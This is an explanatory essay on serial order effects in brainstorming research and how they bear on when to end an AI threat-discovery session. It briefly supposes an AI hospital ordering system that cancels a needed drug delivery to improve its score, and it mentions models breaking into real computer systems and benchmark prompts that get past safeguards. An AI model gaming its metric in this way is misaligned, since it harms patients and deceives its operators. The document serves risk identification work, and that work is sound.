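# Serial order effects and when to stop an idea-generation session

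## The question and how idea sessions are measured

In an idea-generation session, one or more people have a limited time to produce as many answers as they can to an open question. Psychologists have studied such sessions since the 1950s. As a session goes on, people tend to produce ideas more slowly (idea depletion), and the later ideas tend to score as somewhat more original than the earlier ones (the serial order effect). Anyone deciding when to end a session therefore has to weigh the slower pace against the greater originality.

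Suppose a team at an AI company has two hours to list the ways a new system could cause serious harm. After fifty minutes, the list has forty entries. The team was making several suggestions a minute at the start but now makes one every minute or two, and some of the recent ones are old ones reworded. The chair must decide whether to use the remaining seventy minutes or let everyone go. This requires a stop rule, a condition for ending the search for ideas. The rule could be based on the clock, a shared feeling that nothing is left, or a calculation from the rate at which new ideas have been arriving.

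### What a threat-discovery session is for

The team is holding a threat-discovery session to find ways an AI system could cause or enable serious harm. A useful entry on its list is a threat route, which is one sequence of steps leading from the system's abilities or behaviour to a harm. For example, an AI system managing a hospital's orders might improve its score by cancelling slow deliveries, including one for a drug that has no substitute, and nobody notices until the shelf is empty. "Hospital failures" is only a heading, because it doesn't describe the steps that lead to the harm.

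Risk managers call this kind of work risk identification. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places it after planning and before analysing risks, judging whether they are acceptable and reducing them. A route that nobody identifies never reaches those later stages. Teams can start from the many existing documents, but these have known gaps. AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, which favour events that drew public attention, and they cannot include events that have not happened yet. Published risk taxonomies help a team avoid blind spots but can also mislead it into thinking the list is complete. Ziosi and colleagues list identifying events without historical precedent as one of the field's unsolved problems. An obvious approach is to ask people to think of such events, and safety engineers in other industries have long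 used structured brainstorming to do this.

An unlisted route matters because engineers build a test only for a threat that someone has named. Published tests support this. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items for comparing systems. They found that 170 measured only risks that their designers had defined in advance, for instance by trying a fixed set of prompts known to get past a model's safeguards. Another 33 were designed to find new instances of a risk that people already understood, five covered problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely tested as safety issues, and two were designed to find behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

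Besides benchmarks, developers run red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. These exercises could be open-ended, but they need not be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates the safety policies that AI companies publish, gave one company's policy 0% for identifying unknown risks because it provided for red-teaming by human experts only after a system had crossed a set threshold of capability, and not expressly to find new risks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that its pre-release testing had not anticipated four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems, and that other gaps in the tests probably remain.

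This evidence shows that unlisted routes exist and that testing tends to miss them, but not that a group of people with a whiteboard will find them. The two benchmarks that were exceptions in the review used other methods. One had a language model write the test questions, and the other had several AI agents interact and recorded what happened. How much a session yields, and for how long, has to be measured, and most of the careful measurements come from a much simpler task.

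### The alternate uses task

In the alternate uses task, a person lists unusual uses for a common object, very often a brick. The psychologist J. P. Guilford and his colleagues devised the original in the 1950s. In the version still on sale, described on Mind Garden's *Alternate Uses* page, each item names an object and its ordinary use ("BRICK (used for building)") and asks for up to six others. A use counts if it is possible for that object, differs from the stated one and is not too vague. Researchers today usually drop the limit of six and set a time limit instead, commonly two or three minutes per object.

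Typical answers for a brick include building a wall, building a house, a paperweight, a doorstop and a vase. The scoring rules in *Acute effects of different resistance training intensities on creative thinking*, an experiment with university students, show how researchers count them. Fluency is the number of valid uses, after the raters strike out anything irrelevant, incomprehensible or repeated. Flexibility is the number of different categories: the wall and the house both fall under construction, while the paperweight and the doorstop each open a category of their own. (Under Guilford's wording the wall and the house would presumably earn nothing at all, since building is the use already given.)

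The task is useful because anyone can do it in minutes and the answers are short enough to score by the thousand. But it differs from a real meeting in that participants need no expertise to think about bricks, work alone, have no stake in the answer, and finish much sooner than the team in the example would. Findings from the task are best read as evidence about how people search their memories and combine what they find there. Whether the same pattern holds among specialists over two hours is a separate question.

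### Three ways of scoring originality

Originality means how uncommon or remote an idea is. Researchers usually score it by asking people to rate ideas. Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum (2009), in *A snapshot of creativity*, had three research assistants rate every answer from 1 ("not at all creative") to 5 ("very creative"), with the guidance that creative ideas are uncommon, remote and clever. The researchers first sorted the answers alphabetically so that raters couldn't tell whether an idea had come first or last. This is important in studies of serial order, because a rater who expects late ideas to be better may score them higher. Raters also differ about what is creative, and they get tired. In that study, two three-minute tasks with 226 students produced 3,224 answers, which took 9,672 separate ratings. Beaty and Johnson (2020), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, cite fatigue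 among undergraduate raters as one cause of unreliable scores. Some studies still achieve good agreement between raters.

A second method scores answers by counting how rare they are. In the strictest version, which Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan introduced in 1965, an answer earns a point if only one person in the sample gave it. A gentler version uses the answer's share of the total. In the worked example in *Dopamine supports idea originality*, "vase" makes up eight of 20 answers for a brick, so its relative frequency is 0.40, which marks it as a common idea. Rarity depends on the size of the sample. Silvia and colleagues explain that most answers from 20 people will be unique, but many will stop being unique once 200 more people join. In a threat-discovery session with six participants, nearly every entry would count as rare, including some that any other specialist would have named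 at once. Somebody still has to judge whether "a brick walkway" and "a brick path" are the same idea, and it is harder to judge whether two threat routes are the same.

Scoring answers by computed distance in meaning requires neither raters nor a large sample. A program uses a large body of text to represent words as points in a space, placing words that appear in similar contexts close together, so "hammer" is much closer to "nail" than to "tissue". An answer's score is its distance from the object in the question. This method is fast and repeatable, but it can give nonsense high scores. Beaty and Johnson describe an earlier experiment in which people were asked for common, creative or random responses. The random responses were the most distant, followed by the creative ones. Distance also doesn't match human ratings very closely. Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring German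 Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, cite correlations from 0.23 in Hebrew to 0.52 in English, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Language models trained on examples of human ratings now do much better, reaching 0.7 or 0.8 in some studies, but they reproduce the raters' idea of originality, including its flaws.

The choice of scoring method affects the findings. Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly (2026), in *"Robust" but Tiny*, applied all three methods to the same 4,752 answers, which 202 people had given for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope. Later answers scored as more original by every method, though position in the list explained at most about 3.5% of the variation in scores. The methods agreed poorly on how steeply each person's originality rose, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.23. A claim that late ideas are "more original" is therefore incomplete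 unless it specifies who or what scored them.

### Four quantities that change during a session

Much of the confusion about when to stop comes from treating several measurements as one. At any moment in a session an observer could record:

- the number of ideas per minute;
- the average originality of those ideas;
- the chance that the next idea is unusual, meaning that it clears some bar such as a rating of 4 out of 5;
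- the yield, here the number of new unusual ideas per minute.

Average originality can rise while the yield of unusual ideas falls. Suppose a team produces 30 ideas in its first ten minutes, with an average originality rating of 2.0, and six of them are unusual. In a later ten minutes it produces eight ideas, with an average rating of 2.5, and three of them are unusual. The average has risen, and the chance that the next idea is unusual has nearly doubled, from 20% to 37.5%, but the yield has halved, from 0.6 unusual ideas a minute to 0.3.

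The arithmetic behind this is a single product. If *r* is the number of new ideas per minute and *p* the chance that any one of them is unusual, then

yield = *r* × *p*.

In the example, *r* drops from 3 to 0.8. To keep the yield at 0.6, *p* would have to rise to 75%, and a small effect is unlikely to raise it that far. Since *p* cannot exceed 100%, no improvement in quality can restore the yield of the opening minutes once the team produces fewer than 0.6 ideas a minute in total.

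Average originality can also rise while the chance of an unusual idea falls. If eight of the first ten ideas are rated 1 and two are rated 4, the average is 1.6. If nine of the next ten are rated 2 and one is rated 4, the average rises to 2.2, but the number of unusual ideas drops from two to one. The average rose only because the least original answers ran out. A study that reports only averages cannot rule this out, and for a team looking for the one approach everyone else missed, the highest-rated ideas matter more than the average.

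Studies of serial order also tend to leave out time. Barbot and colleagues modelled originality against the position of an answer in a person's list. Studying serial order requires this, but it spaces ideas evenly even if the tenth took five times as long to arrive as the second. The person chairing a meeting has to decide whether to continue for more minutes, so the yield is the right measure for that decision, though it isn't enough to settle it. In the example, the late ten minutes added three unusual ideas even though the yield was falling. Whether three ideas are worth ten minutes of six people's time depends on what an idea is worth and what those people would otherwise be doing.

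### Originality, plausibility and severity

Originality alone is not enough to judge a threat list. In safety standards, the size of a risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and an idea's rarity is evidence of neither. An outlandish route to harm may be impossible, while one that all six participants write down in the first five minutes scores low on rarity but may still be the most likely way for the system to hurt someone.

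Creativity researchers face a milder version of the problem because they normally define a creative idea as both new and useful. According to *Assessing novelty, feasibility and value of creative ideas with an unsupervised approach*, studies often score only novelty. Some studies do rate the two separately. In *Semantic associative abilities and executive control functions predict novelty and appropriateness*, trained raters scored each use for a brick or a can on novelty and on appropriateness, meaning whether the use made sense. Appropriateness roughly corresponds to plausibility. Severity has no counterpart in these tasks because a bad use for a brick has few consequences.

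*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one AI developer's criteria for the risks it will track. There must be an identifiable causal pathway to a severe harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy, and the company must be able to measure the capabilities behind it. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost without advanced AI. A threat can be net new even if it is already familiar, so this criterion does not measure originality. A route to harm that no one has thought of before is unlikely to have an existing test, so a session that applied the measurability criterion too early would throw out some of the ideas it was held to find.

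For threat discovery, the product needs a third factor. The yield of useful routes is the number of ideas per minute, times the share that are not yet on any list, times the share of those that turn out to be plausible and severe. Experiments with bricks measure the first factor directly and the second roughly, but they provide little evidence about the third. That share could rise or fall late in a session, because people who have used up the obvious routes may reason more carefully about the system or may start proposing far-fetched routes. If three of the six unusual ideas from the team's first ten minutes are plausible and severe, but only one of the three from the later ten is, the useful yield has fallen by two-thirds even though the average originality of the ideas has risen.

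## Timed experiments on early and late ideas

In the 1940s psychologists noticed that when people list as many words of one kind as they can, the rarer words tend to come late. In 1957 J. P. Guilford, who had devised the alternate uses task, and his colleagues Christensen and Wilson tested whether ideas follow the same pattern. Beaty and Silvia (2012) describe the method in *Why do ideas get more creative across time?* Adults worked for 12 to 16 minutes on each of several tasks, such as finding unusual uses for an object or titles for a plot. Every two minutes they drew a line under their latest answer, so the researchers knew roughly when each answer was written. Answers became more creative over time, both in the plotted curves and when the researchers compared the first half of the task with the second.

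Four years later Sidney Parnes had people list uses for a wire coat hanger, and an independent rater judged each use for uniqueness and usefulness. Basadur and Thompson (1983) report in *Usefulness of the Ideation Principle of Extended Effort* that untrained participants had more of their good ideas in the second half of their lists than in the first. Trained participants had more in the last third than in either earlier third. Parnes concluded that continuing after the first burst of ideas is worthwhile.

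His finding is easy to misread because he divided each person's list of ideas, not the time spent writing it. Suppose someone lists 20 uses, the first ten in two minutes and the other ten in eight. If three of the first ten and five of the second ten are good, the second half of the list has more good ideas. But the first half has more per minute, 1.5 against about 0.6. A researcher who split the same session at the five-minute mark would be comparing equal periods with unequal numbers of ideas. Early researchers used both kinds of split and treated them as tests of the same effect.

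### People who stop early

Splitting a person's answers into halves is also crude. Beaty and Silvia point out that if someone gives 20 answers, the tenth and eleventh fall in different halves even though they are consecutive, while the first and tenth fall in the same half. Comparing two halves also can't show whether originality climbs steadily or jumps early and then levels off, which matters for deciding when to stop.

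Excluding people who gave few answers weakened the evidence more. Christensen and his colleagues left out of their curves anyone with fewer than six, eight or ten answers, depending on the task. In an experiment Ward published in 1969, most participants gave no answers in the later intervals, so many of his analyses omit some participants. The more creative participants were less likely to drop out.

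The average rating can rise or fall over a session just because some people stop early. Suppose ten people each produce equally original ideas throughout. Five give five ideas each, all rated 1.5, and then stop. The other five give ten ideas each, all rated 2.5. The average rating is 2.0 at each of the first five positions and 2.5 at each of the next five, so the curve rises by half a point although nobody improved. If the two groups' ratings were swapped, the curve would fall by half a point. Leaving out the people who stopped early removes the false slope, but the curve then describes only people who produce many ideas. It is better to keep everyone and compare each person's late ideas with their own early ones.

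### Ten minutes on a brick

Beaty and Silvia gave 133 undergraduates in North Carolina ten minutes, several times the usual limit, to type creative uses for a brick, and software recorded when each answer arrived. Three raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their order, who wrote them, or how many each person gave. The statistical model then related each answer's creativity to how early or late it arrived compared with the average arrival time of that person's answers. The model could include students who gave only four answers as well as those who gave twenty.

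The students gave 13.6 ideas each on average (with a standard deviation of 6.6). Most came early: there was a burst in the first two minutes and a swift decline after it. Creativity moved the other way, rising and then flattening towards the end. The fitted curve was

creativity = constant + 0.138*t* − 0.018*t*²,

where *t* is the number of minutes before or after the person's average answer. The units belong to an underlying scale that the model infers from the ratings, so 0.138 is not a fraction of a rating point. The shape is easier to interpret. The slope at any moment is 0.138 − 0.036*t*, which reaches zero when *t* is about 3.8. For a student whose answers arrived on average four minutes in, the curve would top out just before the eighth minute. A parabola has to turn over somewhere, so the exact minute deserves little weight, but most of the improvement had clearly happened before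 the ten minutes were up. (The improvement was also much weaker among students who scored high on reasoning tests.)

These two curves show the pace of ideas and their quality, which are the two factors in the yield, but Beaty and Silvia did not multiply them. Each rater gave at least three-quarters of the answers a 1 or a 2, so a typical student had at most three or four ideas that a given rater scored 3 or higher. A person chairing a meeting would most like to know when those few ideas arrived, and a rising average doesn't show that.

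### A dispute about size

Most researchers describe the serial order effect as robust, meaning that it keeps turning up. Studies have found it in adults and in children as young as four, but until recently few researchers asked how big it was. Barbot and colleagues did, using the garbage bag, paperclip and rope answers, which came from people in Germany. They expressed the effect as Cohen's *d*, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium, and as the share of the variation in scores that an answer's position explains.

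| Scoring method | Cohen's *d* | Variation explained by position |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.31 | 2.35% |
| Rarity in the sample | 0.38 | 3.53% |
| Computed distance in meaning | 0.06 | 0.10% |

They also converted the statistics from earlier experiments to the same scale. Beaty and Silvia's result came to about 5%, and several others to less than 2%. One experiment, which showed people example answers, came to about 14%. The true figures may be lower, since researchers who find no effect are less likely to write up their results.

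Like Beaty and Silvia, Barbot and colleagues found that the improvement slowed. On human ratings it began to reverse at the very end of the list. Allowing for this bend added little, however. The squared term explained 0.43% of the variation in human ratings, 1.67% in rarity and 0.03% in computed distance. (Those are the figures in the paper's results; its discussion gives the first two the other way round.)

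An answer's position explains about 2% of the variation in ratings, but it could still nearly double the chance that the next idea is unusual. Percentages of variation can be misleading here because they compare the effect of position with all the other reasons why one idea is better than another. In the straight-line model, the human rating rises by about 0.04 points with each further answer, or about 0.4 points from the first answer to the tenth. Answers scatter around that line with a standard deviation of about 0.74. If ratings followed a bell curve and 20% of first answers scored above some threshold, about 37% of tenth answers would score above it. That estimate is generous, because real ratings bunch at the bottom of the scale and the improvement tails off.

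By the same arithmetic, if the tenth idea takes more than about twice as long to arrive as the first, that gain is gone and the yield of unusual ideas has already dropped. Barbot and colleagues did not analyse arrival times, so their results don't show whether this happened. In Beaty and Silvia's experiment, the pace of ideas fell steeply from the third minute.

The short time limit makes the result even harder to generalize. Participants had only two and a half minutes per object and gave about eight answers, or roughly three a minute, while Beaty and Silvia's students averaged 1.4 a minute over ten minutes with the brick. Nearly all the newer data therefore come from a period that, for those students, was mostly an opening burst of ideas. The data are good evidence that ideas improve only slightly in the first two or three minutes, but very weak evidence about minute nine. The effect was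 larger in the longer task, perhaps because it takes time to build up, but the two experiments also differed in their instructions and objects. It is also unknown whether the German raters could see the order of the answers. If they could, they may have scored the late ones too high, which would overstate the improvement.

The effect also varied by object, at least when the researchers scored answers by rarity. It was strongest for the paperclip and weakest for the rope. Barbot and colleagues suggest this is because several uses for a paperclip are so obvious that more than 30% of people give them, usually near the start, while no use for a rope is as common. Answers that come after the obvious ones then look rare by comparison. If so, the size of the effect depends partly on how many obvious answers there are. A team listing harms from a familiar kind of system would see a sharper change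 between its early and late entries than a team working on an unfamiliar one, even if both were thinking equally hard.

Barbot and colleagues found that people whose ideas improved steeply with one object, such as the paperclip, did not reliably improve steeply with another, such as the rope. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency between objects, the rate of improvement scored 0.31 for human ratings, 0.25 for rarity and zero for computed distance, while the number of ideas a person gave scored 0.84. These results don't support trying to identify the people who warm up slowly and keeping only them in the room. The researchers acknowledge that eight answers are very few from which to estimate a slope, so they could have missed a faint but stable difference between people.

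### Fewer ideas or better ones

Gonthier and Besançon (2024), in *It is not always better to have more ideas*, tested whether people who produce more ideas have better ones, as would seem to follow if later ideas are better. In their data, from 595 people and four tasks, later ideas were more original, but people who gave fewer ideas had more original and more detailed ones at every position in the list. For example, the third idea of someone who gave five tended to be more original and detailed than the third idea of someone who gave fifteen.

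This bias is the opposite of the one in Ward's experiment, where the more creative people remained at the end, which would push a pooled curve upwards. In Gonthier and Besançon's data, the late ideas come from prolific people whose ideas are less original on average, so a pooled curve would understate how much each person had improved. The direction of the error can't be known in advance because it depends on who tends to keep going, which varies between samples.

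The two most recent analyses also differ on who gains most from continuing. According to Barbot and colleagues, Gonthier and Besançon found that prolific people improved more steeply but never caught up with the others. In the German data, less prolific people improved more steeply. Until someone explains the difference, the number of ideas a person has given so far is a poor guide to whether to ask them for more.

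Gonthier and Besançon's results also don't show that a chair should ask for fewer ideas, because they compared different people, and the ones who gave short lists may simply have been choosier. In *Generating More Ideas Makes Me Feel Better*, Puente-Díaz and Cavazos-Arroyo (2025) randomly assigned 416 business students in Mexico to propose either one idea or three for a new business that needed little money to start. Two judges scored every idea from 1 to 10. The single ideas averaged 3.3 for originality, and the first of the three ideas averaged 3.0, so people do seem to take more care when they have only one chance. Yet the highest-rated idea from each set of three averaged 3.7. Some of the gain over single ideas comes from picking the best of three attempts, but a team that wants the best idea on the list still benefits from it.

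*When does a paper clip become a sundial?* (2013) reports that people who wrote more elaborate uses for a paperclip listed fewer uses, and so fewer original ones. This is compatible with Gonthier and Besançon's result because it concerns the number of original ideas, while theirs is an average per idea. Gonthier and Besançon recommend that researchers score either a person's best two ideas or the number of good ones, instead of averaging over whole lists. Counting the good ideas is close to what a threat-discovery session needs.

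### The last few answers

The problem of who is still answering is easiest to see in an experiment on arithmetic. In *Generating mathematical strategies shows evidence of a serial order effect*, Shaw, Yeghyayan and colleagues (2024) gave 155 students eight minutes to find different ways of working out 820 − 410. The column-by-column subtraction taught in schools scored 1 out of 4 for creativity. One student scored 4 by subtracting both numbers from 1,000 and then taking the difference between the results.

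More than 90% of the students gave at least three strategies, and the average was 5.3. After that, each step down the list cut the odds of a further strategy by about 60%. Only eight students reached a ninth strategy and only five a tenth. The average creativity score rose at first, levelled off and then rose again over the last few positions. Shaw and colleagues warn that a few inventive students probably produced the late rise. Because the final average comes from only five students, one of them can change it a lot. The late rise is therefore weak evidence that persisting past the eighth idea leads to more creative ones.

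Comparing people with themselves removes only part of this problem. It can show how the five improved, but not what the other 150 would have written if they had been able to go on. They presumably stopped because they had nothing they thought worth writing; in a pilot study, participants ran out of ideas after about six minutes. The late ideas are thus missing for a reason related to their quality, and no statistical model can recover them from the answers people did give. This matters less for a chair than for a psychologist, since a meeting has to be judged by what its members actually produce, and a person who has fallen silent adds nothing. But a stop rule has to work for everyone in the meeting, and a published curve of originality by position describes only the people who still had something to say.

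### Managers, business ideas and usefulness

The raters of the arithmetic strategies gave no credit for efficiency, and the top-scoring strategy was a laborious way to do a sum that most adults can do in their heads. Two sets of experiments come closer to practical problems and take some account of whether an idea is useful.

Basadur and Thompson studied managers, engineers, hospital administrators, military researchers and other professionals attending training courses. In their first study, 101 people defined a shared problem together and then spent five minutes alone listing solutions. In the second, 264 people worked in groups of four. They spent about two hours defining each member's work problem and then ten minutes listing ideas for it. Afterwards the person with the problem picked a preferred idea, and the researchers recorded its position on the list.

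| Where the preferred idea came from | First third of the list | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 people listing ideas alone | 39.6% | 25.7% | 34.7% |
| 264 people in groups of four | 44.7% | 31.4% | 23.9% |

In Basadur and Thompson's results, the first third of the list contained more than its share of preferred ideas. If position made no difference, the last two-thirds would contain 67% of them, but the figures were 60% and 55%. The gap could be chance for people working alone, but it is too large to be chance for the groups. Since people usually produce ideas more slowly as they go on, the first third probably also took the least time, which would make the advantage of the early minutes even bigger. Basadur and Thompson presented the results as support for extended effort because the preferred idea came from the last two-thirds more often than from the first third, which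 is an odd comparison between parts of unequal size.

Their practical advice still holds, but less strongly. A person who stopped after the first third would have missed the preferred idea more than half the time. One participant, who wanted consistent results from a test of jet fuel, listed 16 ideas and judged the best four to be numbers 3, 4, 15 and 16, with number 15 the favourite. Stopping at ten ideas would have lost the favourite but kept numbers 3 and 4, and the study does not show how much worse off the participant would have been with one of those.

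People may also prefer an idea that isn't their best. When Puente-Díaz and Cavazos-Arroyo asked students to choose the most creative of their own three business ideas, 52% chose the first, although judges rated the later ones as more original. The same preference for first ideas could have inflated the first column of the table. The group results are harder to interpret because people sometimes bring their best ideas to a meeting and say them first. The two studies also differed in the length of training, the time allowed for listing and the time spent defining the problem. Basadur and Thompson wondered whether the long preparation had made the good ideas come earlier, but their data can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

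The business students' ideas also received a separate score for usefulness, which is rarer. Over the three ideas, average originality rose from 3.0 to 3.15 to 3.4, while effectiveness, meaning whether the judges thought the business would work, fell from 6.8 to 6.5 to 6.4. The sum of the two averages is almost the same for the first and third ideas. Everyone in this condition gave exactly three ideas, so the trend can't be due to some people stopping earlier than others. But three ideas are very few for a session. Puente-Díaz and Cavazos-Arroyo suggest that some participants put a sensible proposal first and left the most original and least workable one until the end. If so, the pattern reflects the order in which people chose to present their ideas, and it might not continue to a tenth or twentieth idea.

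In Parnes's coat-hanger experiment, by contrast, the rater considered usefulness as well as uniqueness and still found more good ideas late in the list. The results may differ because an odd use for a coat hanger is easy to try, whereas an odd business has to find customers. A threat route seems closer to the business, since it has several steps that must all work, and a surprising first step doesn't make the others more likely to succeed. There is therefore reason to expect routes to become somewhat less plausible as a team moves away from the obvious ones, but nobody in these experiments measured this for anything resembling a threat.

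### From ten minutes to two hours

The team in the opening example had been working for fifty minutes, about three times as long as the longest of these tasks. The fitted curves describe ten minutes reasonably well, but they can't be extended to much longer sessions. At two hours, Beaty and Silvia's curve for creativity would fall far below the lowest possible rating, and the matching curve for output would bend upwards to hundreds of ideas a minute per student. For this reason, Shaw and colleagues call for experiments that last hours or days.

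How far these results apply to the team depends on how it uses its two hours. If it spends them all on one broad question, the experiments suggest that the pace will drop within minutes and the gain in originality will level off soon afterwards. After that, little would offset the falling pace, and the yield would fall roughly in step with it. This assumes that nothing happens in the second hour that did not happen in the first ten minutes. The students with the brick had only their memories and imaginations to draw on, but a threat team can open the system's documentation, try something out on the system itself or hear from a colleague who knows how the hospital's orders are really placed. Any of these could start a new run of ideas that the laboratory results would not predict.

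The team could also divide its time among narrower questions, such as what might go wrong with ordering, then with billing, then with the system's access to patient records. The session would then be more like a series of short tasks, so the laboratory results would apply more directly to each one. Barbot and colleagues' participants started a new list for every object, and Basadur and Thompson's groups spent ten minutes on each member's problem in turn. The team would decide every ten minutes or so, rather than once in an afternoon, whether to keep working on the current question or start the next. Ideas come much faster at the start of a new question and, by the figures above, are only modestly less original on average. The case for moving on is weaker when the questions overlap, because many of the quick early answers to the second will already be on the list from the first.

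## Experiments on why later ideas differ

How long a session should run depends partly on why later ideas are more original. If original ideas take time to come to mind, the chair can only wait for them, but if people reach them by changing how they search, the chair could ask for that change in the first minute.

### Spreading activation and deliberate control

The older explanation comes from the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick's 1962 theory of creative thinking. As Beaty and Silvia describe it, memory is a network of concepts, and thinking of one concept partly activates its neighbours. "Brick" brings up "wall" almost at once because the link is strong. The activation then spreads to concepts that have less and less to do with bricks. Someone who writes ideas down as they come to mind will therefore give the common ones first and the remote ones later. Remote ideas also take longer to reach,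 so this associative account explains both the slowing pace and the rising originality solely by the time activation takes to spread.

Beaty and Silvia proposed instead that ideas improve mainly because of executive control, the deliberate direction of one's own attention and thinking. Most people start with an easy strategy, such as remembering uses they have seen, and only later switch to a better one. They also tend to work through one obvious category (a brick can build a wall, a fireplace or a garden path) until they get stuck and have to try another. Meanwhile, they must keep obvious answers and those they have already given from blocking new ones. All this takes a while, so ideas improve over the session even if the passage of time has no effect by itself.

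Both accounts predict that originality will rise, so another rising curve can't show which is right. Better evidence comes from asking people how they found their ideas and from checking whether originality follows a different curve in people with stronger control.

### Remembered uses and new ones

In *Divergent thinking*, Gilhooly, Fioratou and colleagues (2007) asked 40 students to think aloud while they wrote down uses for six objects, with two minutes for each. Another 64 students did the same task in silence, in case talking changed how students worked. The two groups produced almost the same number of uses (27.3 and 26.4 over the six objects), and a judge rated the uses as about equally novel. The researchers split the transcripts into 2,343 short phrases and found four main strategies.

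| Strategy | Example | Average position of the first phrase showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a known use | Remembering that one's father used a brick to stop a car rolling away | 2.6 |
| Taking the object apart | Removing a shoe's laces to tie up one's hair | 5.3 |
| Trying out a broad kind of use | Asking whether a barrel could be transport, then floating things down a river in it | 5.4 |
| Starting from a property | Poking holes in paper with a pencil because it is sharp | 6.1 |

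When results were averaged over the objects, recall came first for 39 of the 40 students. Students who relied heavily on recall gave longer lists, while those who often took objects apart gave more novel lists. This fits the executive account well, since people appear to change strategies partway through.

However, the figure of 39 out of 40 depends on the researchers' decision to count a use as recalled if a student stated it without explanation. A student who quickly worked out a new use without explaining how would have been counted as remembering it. Unexplained uses made up a third of all phrases, and only about 9% of phrases mentioned a specific memory.

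In Gilhooly and colleagues' second experiment, 103 students spent two minutes listing uses for a tyre or a barrel, then circled the ones they had never seen or heard of before. Typical old uses for a tyre were a swing and a crash barrier, while new ones included a picture frame and waist protection. On average, old uses came at position 3.5 in the list and new ones at 5.8. A judge rated one old and one new use from each of 20 students for novelty, and the new ones averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for the old ones. People therefore tend to list uses they remember before they invent new ones.

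The students also took two word tests. Those who listed more words beginning with H gave more new uses, and those who named more animals gave more old ones. The relationships were modest, with standardized coefficients of 0.34 and 0.29. Naming animals mostly means following existing links in memory, whereas finding words by their first letter means ignoring those links. Gilhooly and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that new uses require more control.

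An idea that someone remembers can still be new to other people. Recall contributed separately to novelty in the first experiment, presumably because some students had seen objects used in odd ways. This probably matters more among specialists. For example, a hospital pharmacist might recall in the first minute that the ordering software once dropped a drug with no substitute for a week, and that could be the most useful entry on the list.

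### Reasoning ability and the curve

Beaty and Silvia's main test of their account used the students who had spent ten minutes listing uses for a brick. These students also took six tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. If activation only spreads outward, these scores should be unrelated to how fast ideas improve. If control matters, students who reason well should find good strategies early, so their ideas should start out better and improve less.

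The results matched the second prediction. In the fitted model, creativity changed each minute by

0.112 − 0.042*g*,

where *g* is a student's average score on the six tests, in standard deviations above the mean. An average student improved by 0.112 a minute on the model's underlying scale, and a student one standard deviation above average on every test improved by 0.070. High scorers had more creative ideas overall, but they did not have more ideas, and their pace fell just as quickly.

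Beaty and Silvia describe the serial order effect as effectively absent among the highest scorers, whose first ideas were as good as their last. But in the equation, the effect reaches zero only when *g* is about 2.7, and few people, if any, in a group of 133 would average that far above the mean on six tests. It is safer to conclude that the highest scorers' curves were much flatter.

Beaty and Silvia found practically no relationship between intelligence and how long students took to type their first idea (*r* = −0.037). This counts against the associative explanation that the brightest students also started with obvious ideas but kept them to themselves until something better came along, which would have delayed their first response. As Beaty and Silvia acknowledge, this reasoning assumes that activation spreads at the same speed in everyone. If it spreads faster in people who reason well,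 they could reach remote ideas sooner without any special control. Beaty and Silvia call their evidence "indirect and oblique" because they measured neither the spread of activation nor the strategies their students used.

### Conflicting results

A smaller experiment found nearly the opposite pattern. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2017), in *Neural correlates of serial order effect in verbal divergent thinking*, gave 35 students in Shanghai three minutes to generate ideas for each of eight objects. They separately measured three executive abilities, including shifting, which is how quickly a person can change from one task to another. They then compared the originality of each student's first two and last two ideas on a scale from 1 to 5. Better and poorer shifters started with similar averages, 1.92 and 1.95. The better shifters' average rose to 2.19, while the poorer shifters' rose only to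 2.07, an increase that just missed statistical significance. Originality therefore rose more among the better shifters, whereas in Beaty and Silvia's experiment it rose less among people with higher intelligence.

Inhibition, the ability to suppress a habitual response, made no difference to how students' ideas improved. Wang and colleagues did find a difference in electrical recordings from the scalp, which were usable for 24 of the students. Those with weaker inhibition showed more upper alpha activity (10 to 13 cycles a second) over the left front of the brain during early ideas than during late ones. The researchers think this reflects the effort of holding back obvious answers at the start. They may be right, but the pattern could also be due to chance, because they examined five frequency bands and three abilities in a very small group.

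Young children are a useful comparison with adults because their executive control is still developing. In *Serial Order Effect in Divergent Thinking in Five- to Six-Year-Olds*, Bai, Leseman and colleagues (2021) asked about a hundred Dutch children for uses of six objects and had them explain how they thought of each one. The children described mentally altering the object, such as by taking it apart or combining it with something, for 2% of first uses (12 of 598) and 18% of fourth uses. Such ideas were more original on average. The increase looks like the change of strategy that Gilhooly and colleagues found in adults.

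Yet shifting, inhibition and working memory had no detectable influence on how the children's originality changed. Only selective attention had an influence, which the researchers measured by having children find elephants among bears and horses. Children who were worse at this gave more original ideas later in their lists. Bai and colleagues suggest that children whose attention wanders notice more stray objects and recall more distant memories, which seems much closer to the associative account. But several of the tests were too easy to separate the children well, and the children had already done the uses task three times in the previous year and a half. Bai and colleagues also cite a study of adults in which executive abilities made no difference to the curve.

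The executive account can explain most of these findings, which is a weakness. A person who is good at switching might leave the obvious category immediately, producing a flat curve, or exhaust it and then move on smoothly, producing a steep one. Unless researchers specify in advance when a capable person will switch, neither result is strong evidence for or against the theory. The evidence that people change strategy is much stronger than the evidence about who does it best.

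### How people search their memories

Another way to test the accounts is to compare inventing uses with ordinary remembering. When people name all the animals they can, they often produce a run of similar ones, such as cow, pig and goat, before jumping to another group. They also slow down in a regular way. If *R*(*t*) is the number of answers given by time *t*, then roughly

*R*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)),

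where *a* is the total the person would eventually reach and *τ* determines how gradually the pace falls. Psychologists usually explain this by supposing that people keep sampling from a limited store, so more and more of what they find is something they have already said.

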